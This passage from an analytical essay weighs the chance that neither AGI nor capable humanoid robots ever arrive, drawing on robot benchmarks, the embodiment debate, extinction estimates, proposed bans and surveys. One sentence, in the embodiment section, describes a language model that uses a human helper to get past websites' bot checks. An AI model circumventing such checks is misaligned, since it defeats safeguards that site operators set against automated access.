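| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Robots had grilled meat and made a sandwich, but not a pasta dish |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positioned planks while a person drove the screws |

Robots do best where someone can arrange their surroundings. Warehouse picking involves thousands of different objects, but the shelves and lighting stay the same. Slowness is a smaller problem, since a household robot can work while everyone is out.

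Some of these ratings are already out of date. Two months later, Ai and colleagues reported that π0.7 could replace the rubbish bag in a kitchen bin, although it didn't carry the old bag outside.

Public benchmarks can give much lower scores than companies' own tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reports that on the MolmoSpaces benchmark, Physical Intelligence's older model π0.5 scored 20.5%, and a version compressed by Multiverse Computing scored 30.8%. The scores come from Multiverse, which had an interest in the comparison, and they don't cover π0.7. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a robot model will work equally well outside its developer's own tests.

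### Whether more data brings predictable gains

Language models improved fairly predictably as companies trained them on more text. If robots improve in the same way, closing the data gap that Goldberg describes would mostly take money and time. Figure reports such a pattern for Helix 2.5, whose success rate rose predictably as the company added recordings of people. In November 2025, Generalist, a startup that trains its models on large amounts of real-world handling data, reported that its GEN-0 model's errors in predicting the next movement also fell along a smooth curve as the data grew. Fewer prediction errors don't guarantee more finished chores, though, because one bad grip can ruin a whole attempt.

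Physical Intelligence's experiments suggest that the kind of data matters as much as the amount. Removing the most varied 20% of the robot data made its π0.7 model much worse at short, unfamiliar tasks, while removing a random 20% did much less harm. In another experiment, researchers trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry demonstrations, and then on all of them. When they labeled the demonstrations by quality, the model kept improving as they added worse ones, but without the labels, extra data could make it worse.

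The supply of human recordings is growing quickly. 腾讯科技 reports Figure's claim that its dataset, Index, gains about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or 2,100 years of recordings a year. At that rate, Index would take about ten days to overtake the 500,000-hour collections Pei describes, and almost half a century to reach Goldberg's 100,000 years. The recordings also show people rather than robots.

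Success rates can improve slowly even when they improve predictably with more data. Going from 56% to 99% success means cutting the failure rate from 44% to 1%. If every tenfold increase in data halved the failure rate, that would take nearly 300,000 times as much data (about five and a half tenfold increases). Nobody has published a curve that extends far enough to show whether the real requirement is anything like that. Better hardware and practice on the job could also reduce failures without more recordings.

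### Paid work without a remote operator

Manufacturers shipped roughly 15,000 humanoids in 2025, nearly 90% of them from Chinese companies, according to *Media Monitor*. Black puts China's share at more than 97% in the first half of 2026. Nobody seems to have published how many of these machines do paid work on their own. China's UBTECH sent more than 1,000 of its Walker S2 humanoids to factories in 2025, but Briefly's *Humanoid robots step up their game* quotes a UBTECH roboticist saying that deployment "is still at an early stage". People still control humanoids' movements for many activities, partly to collect training data.

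Some of the best financial evidence comes from Agility Robotics, which listed on the stock market in November 2026. Citing the company's disclosures, Black reports that customers have signed contracts worth $300 million for 1,000 fifth-generation Digit robots over three years, or $100,000 per robot per year. Customers due to receive them in the first half of 2027 include the warehouse operator GXO Logistics and the farm equipment maker AGCO. The new Digit charges faster and works longer between charges than earlier versions.

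Black sees a mismatch between that price and the $125,000 cost of materials for the previous model. But customers pay the $100,000 every year, while the company buys the materials once. Each contract brings in $300,000 per robot, so the first 15 months of payments would cover the materials, and the rest could go toward assembly, repairs and support. Agility still loses money because it spends heavily on research and on expanding production.

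Whether Digit is worth its price depends on how many hours it works. At 2,000 hours a year, about what a full-time employee works, it would cost $50 an hour. At 6,000 hours it would cost about $17 an hour, which could compete with human wages in many warehouses if Digit worked about as fast as a person. So far, the Digits in use do only simple tasks such as moving bins.

Other deployments are smaller or harder to check. Sacra's *Figure AI* reports 40 Figure 03 robots at a BMW plant, where earlier Figure robots helped build more than 30,000 cars. Robot.com has put nearly 40 wheeled humanoids to work for about a dozen customers, including one that loads food into delivery robots at a golf course, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. If that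 is accurate, it is impressive, because the connectors are on cables that twist and sag.

The strongest evidence that robots can handle objects for long periods without supervision comes from DYNA Robotics, whose robots aren't humanoids. Rivière and Denain report that its model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. In a commercial laundry, its robot folded over 200,000 towels in three months. This shows that a learned model can be reliable enough for paid work, at least when the items are similar.

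General-purpose models still need a lot of preparation for each job. Businesses using Physical Intelligence's new service upload their own data and adapt the model to each application (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The company also quotes a partner that still has a remote team to step in when its order-packing robots get stuck. Investors may value Physical Intelligence at about $20 billion before it has earned any revenue (Dina, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, 2026).

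Humanoid robots are further behind in homes. 1X sells a humanoid called Neo for $20,000, but a person has to control it remotely for most tasks. Jonathan Hurst of Agility estimates that robots won't do useful work in homes for another ten years.

### Which obstacles are shrinking

Humanoid robots are getting better at working in unfamiliar places. Within a year, Figure went from collecting data in each place its robot would work to completing more than half of its trials in homes the robot had never entered. Data is also getting easier to collect, and coaching may reduce how much data each new chore requires.

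Dependence on people has shrunk much less. Someone still has to choose the task, adapt the model, talk the robot through anything long and unfamiliar, or take over when it gets stuck. DYNA's napkin-folding robot avoids this by doing one repetitive job. No published test has left a humanoid alone in a home for even a day to do an ordinary mix of chores, so its success rate is unknown.

It is too early to judge durability and safety. Figure redesigned its robot's forearms and wrists after problems with their electronics at BMW, but 40 robots in one plant can't show how long the new ones will last in other jobs. Agility designed the new Digit to put down its load and squat when it can't interpret a safety situation, which may help in a warehouse but could be a problem on a staircase. The value of touch is also uncertain. Figure 03 has fingertip sensors, but both versions in the home trials used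 the same hardware, so the results don't show how much the sensors helped.

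## Whether either technology depends on the other

If AGI needed a body, or if a household robot needed AGI, a permanent failure of one technology could block the other. That would make it more likely that neither is ever achieved than if the two were unrelated. The two would also be linked if AGI did the research that produces good robots, as some people expect.

### Whether general intelligence needs a body

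Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on having a body that acts in the world. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence but may not be sufficient. They argue that all agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with that of humans. In their view, language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and a body may be the key to the "actual" kind.

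The examples are weak evidence. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reply that intelligence need not require being an organism, even if every intelligent agent so far has been one. For most of history, everything that could fly under its own power was alive. The distinction between simulated and actual intelligence also matters little here, because whether a system counts as AGI depends on what it can do.

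Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, distinguish weak from strong embodiment. Weak embodiment is the view that understanding language partly consists of activity in brain areas that handle sensation and movement. Hearing the word "kick", for example, activates the brain area for the foot. This is no obstacle to AGI, because software could imitate processes inside the brain. Strong embodiment is the view that parts of the body outside the brain, such as gesturing hands, are themselves part of some thinking. Critics answer that the body may only help to cause a thought, as fuel helps a car to run without being part of the car. But a cause can still be necessary, so for AGI it matters more whether something else could do the body's job.

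Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that something could think without ever having had senses. The "pure thinker" he imagines could prove that there are infinitely many primes, although it couldn't fully understand the colour red or know how to ride a bicycle. If it could also read and write, it could learn about water or Barack Obama from other people's words. Imagining such a thinker doesn't show that anyone can build one, but Chalmers also cites test results. On standardised tests such as law school exams, OpenAI's text-only version of GPT-4 usually did about as well as the version that also handled images.

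Ma and Narayanan think intelligence needs grounding, meaning a consistent link between symbols and something outside them, but that a digital environment can provide it. They describe a language model that earns money online by selling code fixes, identifies which services pay best, and uses a human helper to get past websites' bot checks. They accept that physical intuition may require a body, but deny that intelligence requires physical intuition. However, AGI as defined here would need some physical intuition, because its intellectual tasks include designing a hinge. The sceptic would still need to show that a system can't learn enough of it from text, images and simulations.

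The results of 2026 count against the strong view. Newen and Gallagher describe a theory in which mathematical reasoning is a skill that relies on bodily practices, yet Claude, which has no body, supplied a crucial idea for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did learn from text by people who had bodies, but if that explains its success, an AI can inherit whatever the body contributes. Even controlling a robot may not require a model that can see. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write and improve programs for robot arms. On the hardest simulated tasks, a text-only model with tools that measured the scene beat a model of similar general ability that could view images.

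*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that bodily experience provides mental structures that training on language alone can't, but that the evidence doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible without a body.

Even if AGI did need a body, it wouldn't need a capable humanoid. Fellous and colleagues count simulated bodies as bodies. People born without arms or legs develop ordinary human intelligence, and existing robots already have cameras, motors and some sense of touch. AGI is therefore unlikely to be prevented even if no one ever builds good robot hands.

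### Whether a useful robot needs general intelligence

Robots need intelligence more than AGI needs a body. As Wang and colleagues point out, a working robot meets objects, conditions and tasks that nobody prepared it for, with no engineer there to reprogram it. A humanoid alone in a flat for a month might have to deal with a blocked sink, a handwritten note about the boiler and a guest who is allergic to nuts.

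A capable humanoid wouldn't have to draft a contract or choose a research question, which the nine-year-old in Brooks's delivery example can't do either. It needs a lot of common sense, while AGI needs that and every other intellectual ability at about human level. So the effect of AGI's failure on robots depends on why AGI fails. Robots will probably fail too if machines never learn to cope with unfamiliar situations, but they could still clean bathrooms if machines only lack good judgement about research.

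General intelligence also isn't enough to control a body. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' ability to control several robots, most of them simulated. No model got a humanoid with 29 powered joints to stand up from the floor. Balancing in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models managed one every few seconds, so the researchers had to pause the simulation between commands. When the models moved a robot arm directly, the best completed only 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks.

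The language models did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action model trained to move the arm. That model usually did slightly or considerably worse with supervision than alone, but the strongest language models helped with tasks it couldn't do by itself. This suggests a division of labour in which a specialised controller handles movement and a more general system helps with the unfamiliar parts.

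A later experiment is evidence that better reasoning can make the same robot hardware much more useful. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on a real pair of robot arms with five tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks and setting a cup upright. Astra scored 41% when it wrote a control program in advance and 88% when it chose each command while watching the scene. The live attempts took a median of 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 for the programs, and covered only five scenes per task. Claude Fable 5.1, however, did about equally well with both methods.

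### Whether AGI would solve robotics

An AGI could also help by doing robotics research. Ajeya Cotra argues in a 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that once AI systems take over AI research, their successors could learn new skills, including operating robots, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. That would largely remove the data gap that worries Goldberg.

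Simple versions of this research already exist. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes coding agents that run experiments on physical robots, read the logs, consult the literature and rewrite the training code. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a similar effort at Anthropic, which tested in August 2025 how much Claude could help employees who weren't roboticists program a robot dog. Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was later about 20 times faster than the best team of employees, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted in Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026), but the dog still failed to fetch the ball.

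Fast research doesn't guarantee a reliable robot. Wang and colleagues found that success rates were higher in scenes the agents had set up for their own practice than in scenes set up by a person. Saved skills could also lower performance. On the hardest simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% with no saved skills, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with another model's.

Most of the disagreement about this route is over speed. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) predicts that physical work will be harder to automate than mental work, because data about it cost more and building factories takes longer than copying software. It estimates that, with plenty of AI directing them, the number of robots could initially double in about a year, while the most recent doubling took six years. Daniel Kokotajlo, in Luisa Rodriguez's summary, thinks superintelligent systems could create a robot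 economy within months, partly by converting car factories. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI often has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations, which takes time.

A delay of decades between AGI and capable humanoids wouldn't matter, because the question is whether they are ever achieved. AGI would fail to produce capable humanoids only if no set of artificial parts were good enough, or if nobody wanted them. The second is possible, because an AI could direct human workers through cameras and earpieces, or design machines of other shapes. Forethought expects many early robots to be humanoid, since most equipment suits human workers, but expects later ones to take more efficient forms. But with millions of tireless AI engineers available, building one capable humanoid out of curiosity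 would cost very little.

### Cotra and Lee on brains and bodies

Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated self-sufficient AI in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Asterisk, 2026). They use the term to mean AI systems and machines that could keep increasing their own population if every human died. These would have to run the mines, chip factories and power stations, and repair everything that broke. This is a harder target than AGI or a capable humanoid, because both of those could exist while people still ran the power stations.

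Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. In January 2026 she had written on Planned Obsolescence that it might arrive within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance of never arriving. But he accepts that an AI could one day make all of a society's major decisions while people wearing cameras and earpieces did the physical work, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. AGI would very probably exist in that world, so his figure for "never" is not an estimate of the chance of "neither".

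Cotra and Lee disagree about why today's humanoids aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their AI, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful, and manufacturers could build more of them. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from good enough. He says it falls short of the touch and precision of human hands, and he also points to energy use, reliability and repair costs. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying, however capable its AI. Lee also expects companies to keep pairing cheap specialised machines with people who do the last few per cent of the work.

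Lee's example is Starship, which makes delivery robots that are little more than boxes on wheels. When he saw them six years earlier, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. This is good evidence that deployment is slow, but the robots already existed, and a technology only has to exist to count as "ever" achieved.

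Lee's best argument that capable humanoid robots will never arrive is a comparison with birds. Aircraft outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine with a bird's energy efficiency and its ability to land on a branch. Similarly, a steel and plastic hand may be unable to match one that heals itself. Cotra answered that advanced AI might develop biologically inspired machines instead. Lee then said he didn't want to put forward "a strong thesis that it's never", because enough smart AI would probably "figure something out", though it might take decades. So his remaining doubt about robots depends partly on whether very capable AI arrives.

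In Figure's home trials, changing only the training made the same hardware far more successful, which supports Cotra. But Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding arms did no better when experienced people controlled them, and robot hands wear out quickly, which supports Lee. If software keeps improving this quickly, hardware could become the main obstacle even if software is the bigger one today.

Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is mostly cost, which tends to fall as production grows. If nobody knows how to build one at any price, Lee's comparison with birds becomes more convincing.

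### The chance that both fail

Let $a$ be the probability that AGI never arrives and $b$ the probability that capable humanoid robots never arrive. "Neither" requires both failures, so its probability can't exceed the smaller of the two. Its exact value depends on $q$, the probability that robots never arrive if AGI never does:

$$P(\text{neither}) = a \times q \le \min(a, b)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of never achieving AGI ($a$) is 10% and the chance of never achieving capable humanoid robots ($b$) is 20%. If the two failures are independent, the chance that robots fail given that AGI does ($q$) is also 20%, and the chance of neither technology being achieved is 2%. If $q$ is 60%, the chance of neither is 6%. If $q$ is 100%, the chance of neither is 10%, the highest value that these figures for $a$ and $b$ allow.

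Keeping $b$ at 20% also determines how often robots fail in worlds with AGI. If that probability is $r$, then

$$b = aq + (1-a)r$$

| Robots fail without AGI ($q$) | Robots fail with AGI ($r$) | Chance of neither |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 20% | 2% |
| 60% | About 16% | 6% |
| 100% | About 11% | 10% |

Independence is the wrong assumption because some causes would stop both technologies. A catastrophe or a lasting ban could do it, and so could a permanent halt in the progress of chips or learning methods, which both now rely on. Suppose there is a 4% chance of something that blocks both for ever, and that the failures are otherwise independent. To keep the totals at 10% and 20%, AGI must fail in 6.25% of the remaining worlds and robots in about 16.7%. The chance of neither is then

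$$0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.0625 \times 0.167 \approx 0.05$$

A 4% shared risk therefore raises the answer from 2% to 5% without changing either technology's own chance of failure.

Any dependence between the technologies also limits which inputs are consistent. Someone who is certain that AGI would lead to capable humanoids must set $r$ to zero, so $b$ can't be larger than $a$. They could not combine a 10% chance that AGI is never achieved with a 20% chance that capable robots never are. If capable robots required AGI, the chance of neither would equal $a$. If AGI required capable robots, the chance of neither would equal $b$, and $a$ would have to be at least as large as $b$.

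The evidence fits something between independence and these extremes. Robots need some of the abilities that AGI needs, and AGI would probably help to build them, so $q$ should be well above $b$. Nobody has the data to calculate $q$, and 60% is only an example. But if the chance that AGI never arrives is 1%, the chance of neither is at most 1%, whatever the value of $q$.

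## How extinction, prohibition or stagnation could prevent both

AGI and capable humanoid robots could both be technically achievable and still never arrive if people die out, agree to stop developing them, or run out of new ideas. Chalmers would call these defeaters, and surveys that tell respondents to assume no major disruption leave them out. Such an event makes "neither" true only if it permanently stops both technologies.

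### Extinction before arrival

Human extinction would prevent both technologies if it happened before either was achieved, unless another species later developed them. An AI capable of killing everyone would probably be an AGI, and its existence would already make "neither" false. The relevant figure is therefore the risk of extinction from causes other than AI.

The philosopher Toby Ord published a well-known set of estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected another set from 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compares the superforecasters' median answers with Ord's.

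| Cause | Ord, by 2120 | Superforecasters, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.01% | 0.0043% |
| All causes, including some not listed | About 17% | 1% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. Ord's figures cover any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, while the tournament's cover the population falling below 5,000.

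Without AI, Ord's total is about 7% over a century, or roughly 0.07% a year. Subtracting AI from the superforecasters' total leaves about 0.6% by 2100, or 0.008% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' median for all causes as 6%. The AI experts' median for AI alone was 3%, and subtracting it leaves about 3%, or something like 0.04% a year. These subtractions are rough because the medians for separate causes don't generally sum to the median for all causes.

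All of these numbers are shaky. Ord warned that his estimates indicate only the right order of magnitude, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next two years or less. Readers of the institute's announcement also noticed that the public gave estimates six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. The question format probably affects superforecasters less, but nobody knows how much less.

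### A race between arrival and extinction

Let $p$ be the yearly chance that at least one of the two technologies arrives, and $e$ the yearly chance that humanity dies out first. If both stay constant, and both events can't happen in the same year, the chance of "neither" is

$$P(\text{neither}) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-p-e)^{t-1}\, e = \frac{e}{p+e}$$

With $p$ at 1% and $e$ at 0.1%, this is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. An extinction risk of 0.1% a year is somewhat higher than even Ord's estimate, so 9% is somewhat high for that value of $p$. The table gives other combinations of $p$ and $e$.

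| Yearly chance that either technology arrives | Extinction risk of 0.1% a year | 0.07% (Ord, without AI) | 0.008% (superforecasters, without AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 41% | 7% |
| 1% | 9% | 7% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The chance that extinction comes first depends only on the ratio of $e$ to $p$. After the progress of 2026, 1% a year looks low for the arrival of AGI alone, and if $p$ is 5%, extinction adds at most two percentage points to the chance of "neither". With $p$ at 1% and $e$ at 0.1%, there is a 96% chance that either arrival or extinction happens within 300 years, so an asteroid strike a million years from now hardly affects the answer.

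Extinction matters more if the technology's yearly chance of arriving falls over time. If that chance is $1/(100+t)$ after $t$ years, the technology would eventually arrive if humanity survived. But with a constant 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, humanity has about a 20% chance of dying out first, because the wait could be so long.

The chance of extinction may be linked to the chance of AGI. An AI that falls well short of AGI could still help someone design a pathogen, so the years when AGI is most likely to arrive could also be unusually dangerous.

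### A collapse without recovery

Most disasters would leave survivors. Tournament teams who doubted that AI could wipe out humanity argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and this argument also applies to a war or a pandemic. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that, by 2100, nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, over 50 times their figure for nuclear extinction.

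A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave about as many people as were alive in 2015. It might destroy the chip factories and delay both technologies by decades, but the survivors would still have books, universities and most of the world's engineers.

A collapse would have to be far deeper than that to be permanent. A society starting again might find it harder to industrialise because miners have already taken the coal and ore that are easiest to reach. But it could salvage metal from the old cities, and it would know that computers and electric motors were possible. A slow recovery could still make "neither" more likely by leaving more time for humans to go extinct first.

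### Attempts to ban advanced AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. The signatories wanted the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

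This proposal wouldn't produce "neither" even if every government adopted it. The ban isn't meant to be permanent, since the proposal names two conditions for lifting it. The proposal would also allow an AI that does every intellectual task about as well as a person, which would be AGI in the sense used here. In practice, a regulator might have to stop AI development well short of superintelligence to be safe, but the proposal doesn't include that.

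*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing new AI models. The nonprofits argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering the public, and they quote the companies' own leaders on the danger. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists the development of AGI itself among five practices it calls unlawful. The article found no ruling as of the day after the filing.

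A complete victory would bind five companies under one state's law, and developers elsewhere, including in China, could continue their work. Plaintiffs in other American cases want weaker restrictions. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. OpenAI could satisfy either demand and still build AGI.

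AI companies also face legal pressure against restraint. In September 2026, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had violated antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). But a company that slows down alone can expect its rivals to overtake it.

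None of these efforts targets robots. Physical Intelligence's robot model has only about 4 billion parameters in its main network, so companies could keep improving such models during a freeze on the largest ones. A ban might still slow progress in robotics if robots turned out to need general common sense that only a banned model could supply, or if governments enforced the ban by restricting chips. Otherwise, a lasting ban on AGI would lead to a world with capable humanoids and no AGI.

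### How long restraint lasts

People have given up valuable technologies before. AI Impacts, a research group, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from the first three cases in the table below. The table adds two cases from biology and one from Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the history of technological restraint.

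| Technology | Restraint | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet | Scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments | A journal editor broke the taboo on research in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than 20-fold |
| Nuclear power | Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build | France and other countries kept building |
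| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | Ethics boards have kept such trials rare since the 1970s | Researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018 |
| Human cloning | Nobody has credibly cloned a person since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 | None known |
| Gene-edited babies | Nearly all researchers have refrained | One researcher in China went ahead and was arrested |
| Firearms in Japan | The Tokugawa shoguns restricted them for about 250 years | Japan rearmed in the 19th century |

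These cases show that people can forgo enormous benefits without a world government. AI Impacts values geoengineering, for example, at $1–10 trillion a year. The cases also suggest how a ban could keep reducing the yearly chance of arrival. Companies were learning to build nuclear plants more cheaply as they built more of them, until regulation and public opposition cut construction and that learning stopped. If a ban on AI drove talent and money elsewhere, the remaining researchers would progress more slowly too.

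But most of the examples are about limiting how widely people use something. "Never" requires that nobody builds it even once. By that standard, human cloning is the only success in the table, and it has lasted just thirty years. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread, since copying is easier than inventing. That is reasonable, but it applies less to AI in 2026, because companies have already built systems that come close to some definitions of AGI, and a ban would have to stop development just short of it.

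Some conditions that made past restraint possible are also missing. Verfassungsblog lists three: long development with no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. It finds all three weaker or absent for AI. Robot makers can also sell unfinished products. AI Impacts adds that an inspector can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, while a data centre training an AI may look like one updating a search engine. But only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, so regulators can put pressure on them.

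Most of the historical evidence is about pauses of around 50 years. AI Impacts acknowledges that there is much less evidence about 1,000 years, and suggests that an institution survives that long only if each generation persuades the next to keep it. If each 30-year generation had a 95% chance of doing so, a ban would have an 18% chance of lasting 1,000 years ($0.95^{33}$) and almost no chance of lasting 10,000.

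A ban can still produce "neither" without being permanent, because it only has to outlast humanity. In this example its chance of ending is about 0.17% a year. With Ord's 0.07% yearly risk of extinction, people would die out before lifting the ban about 29% of the time:

$$\frac{0.07}{0.07 + 0.17} \approx 0.29$$

With the superforecasters' 0.008%, the figure is about 4%. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom AI Impacts quotes, sees at least a 50% chance that without AI, people will end up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within 100 years. AI Impacts thinks that the specific dangers he names fall far short of a 50% risk, and that an economic decline like Venezuela's can be reversed.

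These calculations apply only to a ban that covers both technologies and that no country breaks. Such a ban seems much less likely than one on AGI alone, since hardly anyone is proposing to ban humanoid robots.

### A shrinking population with fewer ideas

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones describes how population decline could gradually bring progress to a stop. In many countries women have fewer than two children on average, and if that became permanent everywhere, the world's population would keep shrinking. In Jones's model, new ideas come from people, so a smaller population produces fewer of them.

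In the simplest version, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the population. If the population shrinks at a constant rate $\eta$, so does that growth rate, and knowledge $A$ approaches a ceiling:

$$\frac{A_{\infty}}{A_0} = e^{g_0/\eta}$$

Here $A_0$ is today's stock of knowledge and $g_0$ is how fast it is growing now. If $g_0$ and $\eta$ are both 1% a year, knowledge levels off at about 2.7 times its present amount. Jones also allows for ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones. The ceiling then becomes

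$$\frac{A_{\infty}}{A_0} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta g_0}{\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. With $\beta = 3$ and the same growth rates, knowledge never reaches even 1.6 times its present amount. Jones calls this future the Empty Planet, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

A ceiling on knowledge would prevent both technologies if they needed knowledge beyond it. Jones doesn't connect the model to the yearly chance of arrival, but we can do so if we assume that chance is proportional to the population. If the chance starts at 1% and falls by 1% of its value each year, the yearly chances add up to 1 over all time, and the probability of "never" is about 37%. Unlike most arguments for "never", this one includes a reason for the chance to keep shrinking.

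The world's population hasn't started to decline, though. The United Nations projected in 2024 that it would peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion. If the annual chance of arrival stays at 1% for 60 years and only then begins to shrink, the probability of "never" falls to about 20%. If the annual chance starts at 5% instead and follows the same pattern, the probability is about 0.03%.

Lasting stagnation also requires low birth rates everywhere for a very long time. A population of 10 billion shrinking by 1% a year would take about 1,450 years to fall below 5,000. If even one community kept having large families and its children did the same, it would eventually make up most of the population, and growth would resume. Countries could also offset the decline for a while by training a larger share of their people as researchers.

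The main reply to Jones, which he raises himself, is that AI may do some of the research. The effect depends on whether AI assists researchers or replaces them. Tools that tripled each researcher's output would also triple the yearly chance of arrival, and the probability of "never" in the 37% example would drop to about 5%. It wouldn't drop to zero, because the number of researchers would still be shrinking. But if machines could do even a small, constant amount of useful research on their own, the yearly chance would stop shrinking toward zero, and the model would no longer imply a chance of "never".

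This reply would be circular if only an AGI could do research. But AI systems that fall short of AGI already contribute to it. Claude supplied a crucial idea for the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and coding agents already run robotics experiments. People still choose most of the problems and maintain the machines, so today's systems are closer to assistants than replacements. They would have to improve a lot to keep research going in a nearly empty world, but they have about sixty years to do so before the population starts to fall.

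## What surveys and forecasters say about "never"

Researchers who survey opinion on AGI mostly ask for dates, which reveal little about "never". If a group's combined forecast gives AGI a 50% chance by 2047, the other 50% could all fall in 2048 or all be assigned to "never". The few polls that offered "never" as an answer got very different results.

### Polls with a "never" box

The most informative of these polls, run in 2012 and 2013, is reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about 550 people when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 170 who replied gave the year by which the chance of such machines would reach each of three levels, 10%, 50% and 90%, or ticked "never".

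| Probability | Ticked "never" | Their own chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 people (1.2%) | Over 90% |
| 50% | 7 people (4.1%) | Over 50% |
| 90% | 28 people (16.5%) | Over 10% |

The 16.5% of experts in the last row (28 people) thought only that the probability of AGI would never reach 90%, not that AGI would never arrive. Apparently, 21 of them expected the probability to reach 50%.

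The counts also put limits on the average chance of "never". Two people gave it at least 90%, five gave it 50–90% and 21 gave it 10–50%. If the other 142 all gave dates, their chance of "never" was at most 10%. The lowest and highest possible averages are therefore

$$\frac{2(0.9) + 5(0.5) + 21(0.1)}{170} \approx 4\%, \qquad \frac{2(1) + 5(0.9) + 21(0.5) + 142(0.1)}{170} \approx 18\%$$

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their published averages, so their median date of 2075 for a 90% chance reflects only the respondents who gave a date. They also told all respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

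Some people may not have answered carefully. When asked which research approaches might lead to such machines, 17.8% (about 30 people) ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two people said that the chance would never reach 10%. Unless most of the 30 skipped the question about dates, some of them can't have meant their "no method" answer literally.

One respondent in *Questionnaire Experts Comments* gives a better reason to leave room for "never". The respondent compares AI with David Hilbert's plan to mechanise mathematics, which looked much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, and doesn't think Gödel's theorem prevents AI, but sees it as an example of how a barrier can come from an unexpected direction.

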